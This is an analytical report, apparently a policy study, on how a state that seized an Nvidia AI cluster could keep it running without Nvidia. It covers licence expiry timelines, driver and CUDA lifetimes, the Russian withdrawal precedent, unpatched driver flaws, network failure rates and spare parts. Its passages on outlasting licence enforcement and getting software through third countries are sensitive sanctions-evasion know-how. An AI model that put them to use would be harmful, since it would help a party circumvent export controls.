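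Software copies already on the site are enough to keep current programs running. Nvidia distributes much of its AI software in containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs. Nvidia says that each AI Enterprise application container includes the CUDA libraries, other supporting libraries and the framework. Customers download them from an online catalog using a key that Nvidia issues. After a cut-off, the host could still run the containers it had downloaded but couldn't get new ones, which would matter once it wanted to run newly designed models or close newly discovered security holes.

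### Licences on paper and licences in software

The host could lose its legal right to use the paid software almost at once. Under its licence agreement, last revised in May 2026, Nvidia can end a customer's licences by written notice when it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with the law. American sanctions would presumably qualify. The customer must then stop using the software and destroy its copies. Even a perpetual licence ends if Nvidia terminates the agreement behind it.

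The licences are also non-transferable. If a departing tenant or operator held them, as could happen at Stargate UAE, the host might never have a valid licence. But a government that had just taken over a $30 billion site would be very unlikely to stop using it because of a software contract, so the practical question is which products would stop working.

AI Enterprise, Nvidia's main paid collection of AI software, would apparently keep running after Nvidia withdrew, except for its virtual GPU component. Nvidia says the software runs "with or without a valid license server connection", and that customers need a licence server only for the virtual GPU drivers. It charges per GPU, and sells the software by subscription, by the hour through cloud companies or as a perpetual licence. Some H100 and H200 cards come with five years of it, while owners of Blackwell DGX systems have to buy it separately.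 Lenovo Press' *NVIDIA Software Product Guide* lists subscriptions of one to five years, and perpetual licences only together with five years of support. The host would lose support and updates when a subscription expired, but the cut-off would already have ended those.

Virtual GPU software lets an operator divide one GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing a real one. Nvidia enforces the software's licence by restricting unlicensed machines. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* says a virtual machine starts at full speed with or without a licence. If it still has none after 20 minutes, programs that use CUDA slow down, and after 24 hours CUDA stops working. The guide mainly covers graphics products, but Nvidia's instructions for the AI version refer customers to it and describe the same gradual loss of performance.

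How soon this would affect the host depends on where its licences come from. Some customers use a licence service on Nvidia's own portal, which Nvidia could close to the host immediately. Others run a licence server in their own building. According to Nvidia, that server has no connection to the portal, and the customer loads a licence file onto it by hand. Since version 3.4 of the licence system, these files have been valid for three years from the day of download. If the cut-off came at a random point in those three years, the host would have 18 months left on average. For systems without a network connection, Nvidia also offers licence files stored on the individual machine.

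The end of these licences would disrupt a cloud business that rents out fractions of GPUs, but probably not a large training run, which uses whole GPUs and gains nothing from dividing them.

The fabric manager is the riskier product for training. Nvidia's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) monitors and controls InfiniBand networks like the one planned for Humain's 18,000 GB300s. Nvidia supplies the licence as a file that the customer copies onto the server running UFM. Nvidia's *Licensing* lists subscriptions of one, three or five years. UFM keeps working for two months after a subscription ends, but displays a critical alarm. It then switches to a Limited Mode that blocks, among other things, the interfaces other programs use to communicate with it.

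If the cut-off came at a random point in the subscription, the host would reach Limited Mode after about 8 months on a one-year subscription, 20 months on a three-year one and 32 months on a five-year one. Existing traffic could well continue in Limited Mode, because InfiniBand switches forward data using routes stored in their own memory. But it is uncertain whether UFM would still calculate new routes after a switch failed, which a large cluster regularly needs. Even if it did, any local tools that relied on the blocked interfaces would stop working.

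The effect on cluster managers is harder to judge. Base Command Manager runs the cluster's nodes, and Mission Control is a broader suite that also monitors their health. NVIDIA offers free and paid versions of Base Command Manager, but its product terms cover only customers' legal rights, not what an expired copy does. On GB200 systems, the firmware update tool in Base Command Manager 11 needs a registered Mission Control licence, according to NVIDIA's guide. The guide calls this "Method 1", so there is presumably at least one other way to install an update. Run:ai, which shares out GPUs among users, comes either as software for the customer's own servers or as an online service. The host could lose the online service on the first day.

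### Russia after 2022

Nvidia has already withdrawn from Russia, which had large clusters of its GPUs. It stopped selling there in early March 2022, according to Leave Russia, a database of foreign companies' exits from the country. By July 1, according to press reports in the database, Nvidia had also stopped providing licences for gaming software. It kept a presence there to support its employees and their families, then announced on October 3 that it was "ceasing all activities". The company had worked in Russia since 2003, and its engineers in Moscow contributed to software for AI as well as gaming.

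Tyson reports in *Nvidia Stops All Activity in Russia, Shutting Offices* that Nvidia offered its Russian staff the chance to keep working for it in another country. Russia had brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue. Within seven months, Russian customers had lost official supplies of new chips, the ability to renew some licences, and Nvidia's local engineers.

The clearest damage was to cloud gaming, in which a game runs on a distant server and the player receives the video. In *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, Andreikovets summarizes a report by the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Nvidia had stopped selling and renewing licences for Grid, an earlier name for its virtual GPU software. Kommersant also reported that a server with two Nvidia cards could now serve only two players at once, down from eight, and that cloud gaming prices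 had begun to rise. The drop from eight players to two fits Nvidia's documentation, since an operator that can't divide its cards can give each one to only one player.

According to the same report, problems could also start on the supercomputers of Sberbank (a large bank), Yandex (a technology company) and MTS (a telephone operator), because they used Grid too. The loss of gaming capacity doesn't show that this prediction came true. It is plausible for work that shares GPUs among many users, but a training job that used whole GPUs wouldn't have needed Grid to divide them. The machines could therefore have become less convenient to use but kept most of their computing power.

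In February 2023, according to a headline in Leave Russia's timeline, a shortage of Nvidia cards threatened to slow Yandex's work on AI and drones. Like the earlier warning about Yandex, this was a prediction. A shortage of new cards would limit expansion but would not affect the software on the machines Yandex already had.

On October 23, 2024, users in Russia and Belarus temporarily couldn't download drivers for Nvidia's GeForce cards, which are mainly for gaming. Headlines in the Leave Russia timeline announced that Nvidia had closed access. The next day, www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* reported that downloads worked again, even without software to disguise the user's location. It attributed the failure to a technical error, though Nvidia made no comment. The timeline doesn't record the recovery, so anyone relying on it could easily mistake the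 outage for a lasting ban.

The episode also shows that the Russian cut-off was incomplete. Two and a half years after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, ordinary users there could still download current GeForce drivers from its website, and Russian buyers were still getting new GPUs through other countries. A host that lost all access at once would be worse off, so even if the Sberbank, Yandex and MTS machines have run well since 2022, that would be only weak evidence about a cluster with no software updates and no official source of parts.

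## Running new models and staying secure on old software

Without updates, the cluster's software would keep running the host's existing models. But developers would publish new models that need newer software, and researchers would find security flaws in the old software.

### From a new model to the GPU

A host that lost access to American AI companies could still download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. But to run a model, the host would also need software written for that model's design, and each layer of that software works only with certain versions of the layer below.

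DeepSeek V4, for example, is a Chinese open-weight model. Many operators run such models with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests with it. The April 2026 release notes for vLLM 0.20.0 list the first support for DeepSeek V4. That release also moved to PyTorch 2.11 and made CUDA 13.0 the default. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) give driver 580 as the minimum for CUDA 13.

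| Layer | What DeepSeek V4 needed in April 2026 | Could the host change this layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | vLLM 0.20.0 | Yes |
| Framework | PyTorch 2.11 | Yes |
| GPU kernels | Versions that suit the model and the GPU | Partly |
| CUDA | 13.0 by default, 12.9 as an option | No |
| Driver | 580 or later for CUDA 13, 525 or later for CUDA 12 | Only the open part |
| GPU | Turing (2018) or newer for CUDA 13 | No |

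GPU kernels are small programs that each do one kind of calculation on the GPU. They are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Some come from Nvidia's closed libraries, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for neural networks. Engineers write others in CUDA or Triton, an open-source programming language for GPUs.

The driver is usually what prevents an old system from running newer software. In the vLLM forum thread *Install using --torch-backend=cu129 but try to import cu13*, a user with driver 535 couldn't start a vLLM build for CUDA 13. The suggested fix was to install an older build or a newer driver.

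Nvidia offers two ways around this limit. Its *Minor Version Compatibility* explains that a program built with any CUDA 13 release can run on any driver from 580 onward, though some newer features will fail. The same holds for CUDA 12 and driver 525. Its *Forward Compatibility* describes a downloadable package that lets data center GPUs run programs from a later CUDA generation without a new kernel driver, an exception to the rule that all parts of the driver must come from the same release. The package for CUDA 13.5 works with driver 535, which dates from 2023, so the forum user may have had another option. The package doesn't work with the newer drivers 570 and 590.

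Model developers don't all move to new CUDA versions at once. The model card for Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, a Korean model released in July 2026, recommends a ready-made package based on CUDA 12.9, almost a year after CUDA 13 came out.

Older GPUs can also run some models designed for newer ones. H100s can run models stored in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that only Blackwell GPUs handle directly, because vLLM 0.20.0 emulates the format in software. Kernels are less portable. NVIDIA warns that code using certain features of one GPU generation runs only on the exact type of GPU it was compiled for. A host with GB300s might therefore get a new model's weights but be unable to use the fastest kernels for it because they work only on later chips.

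### Two and a half to five years

NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* sets out how long the company fixes each series of drivers, which it calls a branch. An ordinary production branch gets bug and security fixes for one year, and a long-term branch for three. New-feature branches, for early adopters, have no such support period. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives these end dates:

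| Driver branch | Type | End of life |
|---|---|---|
| 535 | Long-term | June 2026 |
| 610 | New feature | August 2026 |
| 595 | Production | March 2027 |
| 580 | Long-term | June 2028 |

Nothing stops working on these dates. A host that froze branch 595 in December 2026 would miss only about three months of fixes for that branch, although other customers would then move to a newer branch.

How long a frozen driver could keep running new models depends largely on when developers drop support for old CUDA versions. Suppose the host stays on driver 580 from December 2026 but can still download open-source software, as almost anyone with an internet connection can. CUDA 12 came out in December 2022 and CUDA 13 in August 2025. At the same pace, CUDA 14 would arrive in about April 2028.

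According to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), the developers removed CUDA 12 from their nightly test builds in September 2026, 13 months after CUDA 13 appeared, and version 2.14 is the last with ready-made CUDA 12 builds. If they dropped CUDA 13 equally long after its successor appeared, they would do so around May 2029, about two and a half years after the freeze.

A compatibility package could roughly double that. If Nvidia released one that let driver 580 run CUDA 14 programs, and the host got a copy, the same calculation would give early 2032. Such a package seems likely for a long-term branch like 580, provided CUDA 14 arrives before support for the branch ends in June 2028, but less likely for 595. The previous operator's choice of driver branch could therefore give the host a couple more years.

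The GPU itself would stay supported for much longer. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA 13 can't build programs for the V100, Nvidia's leading GPU of 2017, or anything older, though existing programs still run. PyTorch's ready-made builds will drop the V100 starting with version 2.15, about nine years after the GPU's launch. On that schedule, the GB300 would lose support in about 2034.

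The owner of a V100 can still compile PyTorch from source, and PyTorch's developers keep one CUDA 12.6 build in their automatic tests so that they notice if it breaks. A host could also compile from source when CUDA 13 builds ended. New models would therefore take more work to run after these dates, and the work would grow each year as the developers stopped testing old versions.

### Why the date of the freeze matters

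The software for a new GPU generation has its worst faults in the first months after launch, because few people have used it yet. Solar Open, the 102-billion-weight predecessor of the Korean model above, was trained in 2025 on 60 servers with eight B200s each. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, one of the companies involved, lists the problems the team had with the new GPUs. Triton didn't yet support CUDA 13.0, so the team couldn't compile the model into a faster form. The software for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, also produced errors.

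The Solar Open team worked around two problems by patching Triton by hand and changing the attention software. Later PyTorch updates fixed both problems and made training about 11 percent faster. Altogether, training speed rose by 80 percent on the same B200s, mostly because of changes the team made itself. A host with engineers that good could get a lot out of frozen software. But the Solar Open team had Nvidia's Korean office as a partner and knew that proper fixes were coming.

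Firmware for new hardware also takes time to mature. Arcee, an American AI company, trained a model on 2,048 B300s, close relatives of the GB300. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the GPUs had recurrent faults, which firmware updates gradually reduced. A host that froze its firmware before those updates would probably have had to restart its jobs more often for as long as it used the machines.

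New software can also give wrong results without crashing. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0 Update 3* fixes a cuBLAS bug that could cause wrong matrix multiplication results on Blackwell GPUs when certain other kernels ran at the same time. The bug appeared with CUDA 12.8 and remained in the first three releases of 13.0. A second bug, which occurred with very large matrices, also affected the H100. In the *SIGMA* project, Microsoft's engineers took four days to find a numerical bug in their attention software.

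By December 2026, Nvidia and its customers had been fixing Blackwell software for well over a year, so a host that stopped updating its GB300s then would have avoided many of these early problems. Later halls might contain Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, whose software would still be new. Nvidia added early support for Rubin in CUDA 13.4, which requires driver 616 or later for new types of hardware. A host stuck on driver 580 therefore couldn't use Rubin GPUs even if a middleman sold it some.

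### Security flaws that nobody patches

In May 2026, Nvidia fixed 14 flaws in its drivers. The worst scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity and could let an attacker run code, steal data or crash the system, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists five affected driver branches, from 535 to 595, so staying on an old branch gave no protection. After an earlier set of flaws in October 2025, the council recommended installing Nvidia's updates, which an Emirati host might no longer be able to get after a seizure.

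If every quarterly update fixed 14 flaws, a driver frozen for three years would have up to about 170 known ones. The number would be lower if some were in code Nvidia added after the freeze. But it could be much higher, because AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people used to. Attackers can also compare a patched driver with an unpatched one to work out what the patch fixed, so each public fix would help them attack a cluster that didn't have it.

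How dangerous these flaws are depends on who can reach the machines. The worst flaw of May 2026 can be exploited only by someone who can already run programs on the server. A firm that looks after GPU servers for a financial company asked on Nvidia's developer forum, in the post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, whether it had to patch the servers, since they had no outside connection.

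For a host in the same position, disconnecting the cluster from the internet would be the best protection. Training doesn't need an internet connection, so an isolated cluster could train models almost as well as before. Engineers could check new software and data and bring them in on drives, but this is slow and a malicious file could still get through. Isolation also does little to stop a disloyal employee.

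Inference would lose more, because a cluster on a closed government network could serve ministries and the army but not the public or most businesses. As a compromise, the host could put ordinary web servers, with current software and no Nvidia parts, between the internet and the cluster. These servers would pass on only users' text and the model's answers. This would make attacks harder, but text from strangers would still reach the serving engine.

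The choice of serving engine would then matter. An advisory from OSG (2026), an American research computing network, covers flaws in two of Nvidia's serving products as well as in its drivers. The host could fix a flaw in vLLM on its own, because the source code is public. The 0.20.0 release, for example, fixes a flaw in how vLLM downloads files from web addresses, and a competent programmer could probably copy such a fix into an older version.

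Renting the cluster to outside customers would be the riskiest use, because each customer would run its own programs on the servers. A host worried about foreign intelligence services would probably limit access to people it trusts and lose the rental income.

### What the host could do for itself

The easiest remedy is to get the newer software through somebody else. PyTorch, vLLM and Triton are public, and Nvidia's drivers and CUDA releases currently are too. A single copy from a customer in a third country would be enough for the whole cluster, and the host might be able to download some drivers directly, as Russian users did. Each new driver would restart the two-and-a-half-year period and provide roughly as many security fixes as an ordinary customer gets. The host would have to make sure nobody had tampered with the copy, and new drivers might eventually need firmware it didn't have.

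If that failed, the host could maintain the open-source layers itself. Matching the pace of the original projects would be a lot of work, since vLLM 0.20.0 alone contains 752 changes by 320 people. But the host would need only the changes for the models it wanted and the one or two types of GPU it owned. It could skip many small improvements, such as the 2 or 3 percent gains for DeepSeek V4 in the July 2026 release of vLLM. Owners of V100s already have a custom serving engine of this kind.

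Writing new kernels is harder, but old software is not a major obstacle. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) tested kernels for mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each word. The tests used an A100 with CUDA 12.4 and a 2024 version of PyTorch. On batches of 512 tokens (word fragments), the new kernels reached 89 to 93 percent of the speed of a hand-tuned CUDA library. They were faster than the library on small batches but fell further behind on large ones. Small batches are common when a model is answering requests, so the host would lose more speed in training than in inference.

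AI coding tools could do part of this work. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found that one model's first attempts at kernels were correct 10.7 percent of the time in Triton and never in CUDA. Most of the CUDA attempts failed in the surrounding setup code, before anything ran on the GPU. In another test, 22 kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed every check, and the median kernel ran 1.235 times as fast as the standard version. A cut-off host might lose access to the stronger models OpenAI has released since, but it could run an open-weight coding model on its own cluster, which would have plenty of computing power.

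None of these remedies gives the host the source code for Nvidia's closed software. The host could avoid a faulty cuBLAS function by writing its own kernel, but its engineers would still depend on Nvidia's assembler, which turns the kernel into the GPU's machine code. Triton relies on the same assembler. Closed libraries can also limit which GPUs an open project supports. PyTorch's developers dropped the V100 from their CUDA 12.8 builds because newer versions of cuDNN no longer supported it, according to their post *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

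A host with enough time and good AI tools might replace the assembler and the closed part of the driver, though that would be far more work than writing kernels. The host still could not replace the signed firmware.

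## Optical transceivers, switches and the network between GPUs

A large training run needs the network fabric that joins the servers, as well as working GPUs and software. The fabric contains more optical transceivers than the cluster has GPUs, and each transceiver depends on lasers, which age, and on an optical connection that collects dirt. The failure data nevertheless suggest that an Ethernet fabric would not give out before the GPUs do. An InfiniBand fabric would be harder to keep running because nearly all its parts come from Nvidia.

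### From one rack to another

Data going from a GPU to another GB300 rack leave the tray through a network card. Each tray has four of these cards, one per GPU, and each card can send 800 gigabits per second. A fiber runs from the card's transceiver to a leaf switch, which serves a few dozen GPUs. If the destination is on a different leaf switch, the data go up to a spine switch and then down to that leaf switch. Some large clusters also have a layer of core switches above the spine switches.

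Designers usually connect the first GPU in every tray to one leaf switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. So if a leaf switch fails, many trays lose one connection each, instead of a few trays being cut off completely.

Cisco (2026) lists the parts for an Ethernet fabric that joins 1,152 GB300 GPUs, or 16 racks. The cheaper version has one network, while the recommended version has two separate networks, called planes, and connects every GPU to both. NVIDIA (2025) gives switch counts for an InfiniBand cluster with the same number of GB200 GPUs.

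| Parts for 1,152 GPUs | Cisco, one plane | Cisco, two planes | NVIDIA InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf switches | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Spine switches | 9 | 18 | 48 |
| Core switches | None | None | 18 |
| Switches per 1,000 GPUs | 36 | 71 | 113 |
| Transceivers | 2,880 | 4,608 | Not given |
| Transceivers per 1,000 GPUs | 2,500 | 4,000 | Not given |

NVIDIA's design needs more switches than Cisco's, partly because its switch ports run at half the speed. The table leaves out the separate network for storage and management, which adds about 1,800 transceivers to Cisco's two-plane version. At the same ratios of transceivers to GPUs, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have 250,000 to 400,000 transceivers between its GPUs, though a network that large would need a different layout.

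### InfiniBand and Ethernet

InfiniBand is a type of network developed for supercomputers, and Nvidia is almost the only company that makes current switches for it. In Nvidia's GB200 design, the switches, network cards and UFM fabric manager are all Nvidia products. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which covers a newer design for eight-GPU B300 servers, specifies Nvidia transceivers too. Humain's planned machine of 18,000 GB300s would need about 2,000 InfiniBand switches at the GB200 design's ratio, or fewer if it uses newer switches with more ports.

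Many companies make equipment for Ethernet, the ordinary standard for office and data center networks. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ethernet fabrics on which OpenAI and Microsoft train their largest models. Their networking method, MRC, runs on network cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. One of their GB200 clusters mixes switches built on Nvidia chips with switches built on Broadcom chips, so a host with a similar fabric could replace a failed Nvidia switch with another company's. Switches can also run software from someone other than their maker. Alibaba runs more than 100,000 unbranded network devices on software based on SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, according to the SONiC Foundation (2024).

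An Ethernet fabric can still depend on foreign companies. GB300 trays have built-in Nvidia network cards. One of Cisco's GB300 designs also requires a cloud-based controller, which the host could lose on the first day, and some of the switches in that design need a licence for Nvidia's load-balancing features. Another Cisco design puts the controller on the customer's own site, which would be much safer for the host.

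In an InfiniBand fabric, a central program calculates the routes and loads them into the switches. This program is normally UFM, whose licence will eventually expire. The host might be able to use OpenSM, an open-source alternative, but it may not support every feature of Nvidia's newest switches. In most Ethernet fabrics, the switches work out routes among themselves. OpenAI and Microsoft turned that off. Their engineers load a fixed table of routes into each switch at installation and almost never change it, and the network cards pick a path for each packet. A host that took over such a fabric would have no route-calculating software to keep running.

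### How often links and switches fail

Alibaba has published some of the few monthly failure rates for an AI fabric. Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, quotes them: 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and leaf switches fail each month, and 0.051 percent of the leaf switches crash or have a critical error. For a cluster with 100,000 such links, that gives:

100,000 × 0.00057 = 57 link failures a month

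This is about two a day, or 0.7 percent of the links in a year. If the cluster had 2,800 leaf switches, as Cisco's one-plane ratio implies, one or two would fail each month.

Meta's numbers are close to Alibaba's. Switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, or about 15 a month. At Alibaba's rate, 32,000 links would fail 18 times a month. The comparison is rough, since Meta's count includes links between switches but excludes faults that didn't stop the job, but it makes a rate many times higher seem unlikely for a well-run network.

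Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, repeat a much more pessimistic estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first network failure in less than half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is right, but Alibaba's rate implies an average of about 146 years between failures of a given link. That figure describes how rarely links fail during their normal working life, not how long a link will last. At that rate, the cluster's first network failure would come after about 13 hours.

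The network's share of all failures varies between companies. According to *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on surviving network faults, Alibaba attributes 15.8 percent of its training failures to the network, with 9.1 percent from network cards and 6.7 percent from optics. The figure for Microsoft's Azure InfiniBand clusters is 8.3 percent. Borrill cites another study in which network errors ended 20.1 percent of the jobs that stopped early, but half of those errors were communication timeouts, which can have other causes. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) reports that network links cause more failures than anything else in the clusters it describes.

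Wiring may explain part of the spread. Meta puts a switch in each rack, close enough to the GPUs for short copper cables, while many other designs need fiber between the GPUs and the first switch. Fiber needs transceivers, and *SHIFT* notes that these fail more often than copper cables. Cisco's GB300 design uses fiber between the GPUs and the first switch, so a Gulf host should probably expect a larger share than Meta's.

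Many of these failures can be repaired without new parts. In the clusters where links were the main problem, technicians usually fixed them by unplugging a transceiver and plugging it back in or by resetting the network card's driver, and a host could do either without Nvidia.

### Flapping, dirt and slow links

Links often go down and come back on their own, perhaps within a second, which engineers call flapping. Dust can cause it by drifting through the gap that light crosses in a plug-in transceiver, and so can a network card error that makes the link reset. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes flapping as a regular problem on a cluster with AMD's network cards, where some faults went away only after staff cleaned or replaced the transceiver. Technicians can also cause flapping by disturbing neighboring cables while repairing a link.

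Borrill reproduces an industry projection in which a transceiver flaps once in 300,000 hours and fails permanently once in 10 million hours, or about 33 flaps for every permanent failure. At those rates, a cluster with 250,000 transceivers would have a flap every 72 minutes and a permanent failure every 40 hours. These rates are assumptions from a conference slide, and Alibaba's links fail about four times as often as the slide implies, perhaps because Alibaba counts failures that cleaning or reseating can fix. Still, a host that replaced a transceiver after every flap would use up its spares replacing parts that still worked.

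How much a flap slows a cluster depends on how fast the network reacts. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a cluster of 256,000 nodes in which the link between one node and its leaf switch fails. The cluster loses all data sent over that link until the network adjusts. The slowest exchanges of data between GPUs take 53 percent longer if the adjustment takes 100 milliseconds, and 260 percent longer if it takes 300 milliseconds.

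A link that slows down can do more damage than one that fails, because it may not trigger an alarm and, in synchronous training, every GPU waits for the slowest transfer. A failed link does trigger an alarm, and the operators bypass it and restart the job. Links can slow down because of overheating, errors in the network card or a gradually weakening optical signal, which aging lasers can produce. According to Borrill, the connection between a network card and the rest of its server can also drop to less than a tenth of its normal speed without reporting an error.

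Suppose exchanging data takes a fifth of each training step, and one link slows to a quarter of its normal speed. The exchange then takes four times as long, and the whole step takes 1.6 times as long. Ferrero and colleagues cite an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion. In 72 minutes, the job would lose about 27 minutes of work, compared with about ten minutes for a restart on a very large cluster. Hardware faults can slow a link for much longer.

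Software can partly compensate for a damaged network. Ferrero and colleagues built a communication library that measures the speed of each path during training and sends more of the data around the slow ones. In simulations, it made training up to 4.99 times as fast as a fixed plan on the same damaged network, though the team tested the full system on only eight real GPUs. Meta's engineers use a simpler method to find the GPU that is slowing the rest. They add up how long each GPU spends in shared exchanges, and the one with the shortest time is usually the one that arrived late and delayed the others. Salpekar and colleagues built this method into a tool that runs continuously and takes less than five seconds per check, even on 32,000 GPUs. A host would want a similar tool in place before its experts left.

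### Riding out the failures

OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that a cluster's network can run with many broken links. MRC spreads each connection's data over more than 100 paths. When a packet is lost, the network card stops using that path within a few tens of microseconds, resends the packet another way, and later tests whether the path has recovered. Araujo and colleagues report that links between leaf and spine switches in one of OpenAI's clusters constantly drop and come back with almost no effect on training, and that repairing them is a very low priority. OpenAI has started a 75,000-GPU job without giving the network cards a list of broken leaf-spine links, because the cards detect them within a couple of minutes.

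Whole spine switches can fail in the same way. Staff had to reboot four of them during that 75,000-GPU job. In the case the paper describes, a switch stopped forwarding data and training slowed briefly, but rebooting the switch did not affect training.

Links between a GPU's network card and its leaf switch matter more. In a 50,000-GPU job, a faulty transceiver on a leaf switch made four links flap for about a minute, and training slowed by about 25 percent before recovering completely. The job kept running because each network card had four links to separate planes. But all four pass through one transceiver in the card, and if that transceiver flaps, the connections and the job both fail. Araujo and colleagues say this is rare.

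Over several years without repairs, a second plane would keep many more GPUs connected. Suppose nobody repairs anything for five years and every failure at Alibaba's rates is permanent. This is too pessimistic, because many failures need only a reset. About 3.4 percent of the links and 3 percent of the leaf switches would be dead. With one plane, about 23 percent of four-GPU trays would have lost at least one connection. With two planes, a GPU would be cut off only if it lost both connections, and fewer than 2 percent of trays would have such a GPU. The shared transceivers in the network cards would make the two-plane figure somewhat worse, and so would aging, since Alibaba's rates may not hold for old lasers.

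None of this would help much if the network cards' software had a serious bug, because MRC runs on the cards and the host couldn't get a fix. Older fabrics without MRC tolerate fewer failures. But a host with two or more planes could leave many broken links unrepaired.

### Spare transceivers and spare switches

Transceivers are probably the easiest high-technology part of the cluster to replace. Even if each of the 684 link failures a year in the 100,000-link example destroyed both transceivers, the host would need fewer than 1,400 replacements a year, so a stock of about 7,000 would last five years. Factories shipped more than 42 million transceivers of 400 gigabits or faster in 2025, according to Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm. Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market* later reported nearly 20 million in a single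 quarter.

Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's data center transceivers, and two of them, Innolight and Eoptolink, have the highest sales. A host on bad terms with Washington might therefore keep access to most of the market. But Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) points out that the Chinese makers rely on American signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell, and on lasers and other optical chips from American and Japanese companies. Washington could try to stop them from selling to the host by threatening to cut off those supplies.

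Carrying out that threat would leave American cloud companies short as well. Western makers couldn't replace the output of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months, according to Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America's multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained* (2026) describes severe shortages of fast optical parts, which have already pushed cloud builders from two or three suppliers to as many as seven. Such a shortage could delay a new campus that needs 400,000 transceivers. It would be much less of a problem for a host that needed 1,400, although the host might have to pay a high price.

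The replacements also have to work with the host's equipment. Cisco publishes a list of the transceivers and cables it supports on each device, and cloud builders find testing parts from new suppliers burdensome. Some switches read an identification chip inside each transceiver and may reject one they don't recognize. A host that stocked up on the exact models already in its cluster would avoid most of these problems.

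Switches are a bigger problem, especially for InfiniBand. A Chinese Ethernet switch might replace an American one after some reconfiguration, but a failed InfiniBand switch needs a replacement from Nvidia. Switches don't fail often, though. If Humain's machine had 2,000 switches and they all failed at the rate of Alibaba's leaf switches, it would lose about 12 a year. Software bugs caused 17 percent of switch failures in a study of 180,000 switches that Araujo and colleagues cite, so some of those 12 would recover after a reboot. The host might eventually run short of InfiniBand switches, but a hundred spares would probably last most of a decade.

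### Optics built into the switch

Newer switches may be harder to repair. In co-packaged optics, the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit next to the switch chip, inside the same package. This saves power and removes the plug-in transceiver and the gap where dust gets in. But technicians can't replace the optical part when it fails (*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives*, 2026), so the host could eventually lose a whole switch because of one bad part.

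These switches should fail less often. The same paper reports that Meta found about five times as long between link failures with built-in optics as with plug-in ones. It projects that a link with 15 percent spare channels would fail less than once in 100 million hours. At that projected rate, a cluster with 100,000 links would have fewer than nine failures a year, compared with 684 at Alibaba's rate. Faults of all kinds took only 3 to 5 percent of the time in Meta's training job, so the paper's suggestion that fewer network failures could halve the cost of training can't be true of a job like that.

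Some designs keep the laser in a separate plug-in unit, because lasers are among the parts most likely to fail. Yole Group, another market research firm, lists these units among the special parts that Broadcom's version needs, along with its own fibers, connectors and sockets. A host could replace a failed laser if it had the right unit, but far fewer companies make these units than ordinary transceivers. Built-in optics would therefore fail less often in the early years but be harder to repair later. They could still be a good choice for a cluster that has to last five years without support.

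### One cluster becomes several

A network that loses switches usually gets slower before it splits into disconnected parts. In NVIDIA's InfiniBand design, each group of eight leaf switches connects to six spine switches, so losing one spine switch removes about a sixth of that group's capacity. This slows large training runs, but the GPUs can still reach each other.

If the host ran out of core switches, the cluster would split into the 576-GPU units from which NVIDIA builds it. Each unit has its own 32 leaf and 24 spine switches, and the core switches only connect the units. Humain's 18,000 GPUs would become about 31 separate clusters. Each could adapt existing models or train small ones, but could not train a leading model alone.

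The host could delay the split by taking one unit out of service. That would remove about 3 percent of the GPUs but free 56 switches of the same model as the rest, enough spares for more than four years at Alibaba's failure rate.

InfiniBand failures would barely affect inference. Users' requests arrive over the separate Ethernet network, and each eight-GPU group that runs a model can stay within one rack and use its copper links. Even if the entire InfiniBand fabric failed, Humain's 250 racks could still hold 2,250 such groups, as long as the Ethernet switches and the racks kept working.

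## Liquid-cooled rack-scale systems such as the GB200 NVL72

The racks are harder to keep running than the eight-GPU servers they replaced. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 share switches, a copper cable assembly, a power system and a coolant supply, so a single fault can stop nine times as many GPUs as in an eight-GPU server. The early racks were unreliable, and even in the best published record from a GB300 cluster, there were about three times as many interruptions per GPU as in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. A Gulf state could maintain most of the cooling system with people and equipment it already has.

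### Inside the rack

Besides its 18 compute trays, a GB200 rack has nine switch trays and eight power shelves, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two Grace CPUs, Nvidia's general-purpose processors. The switch trays join the GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

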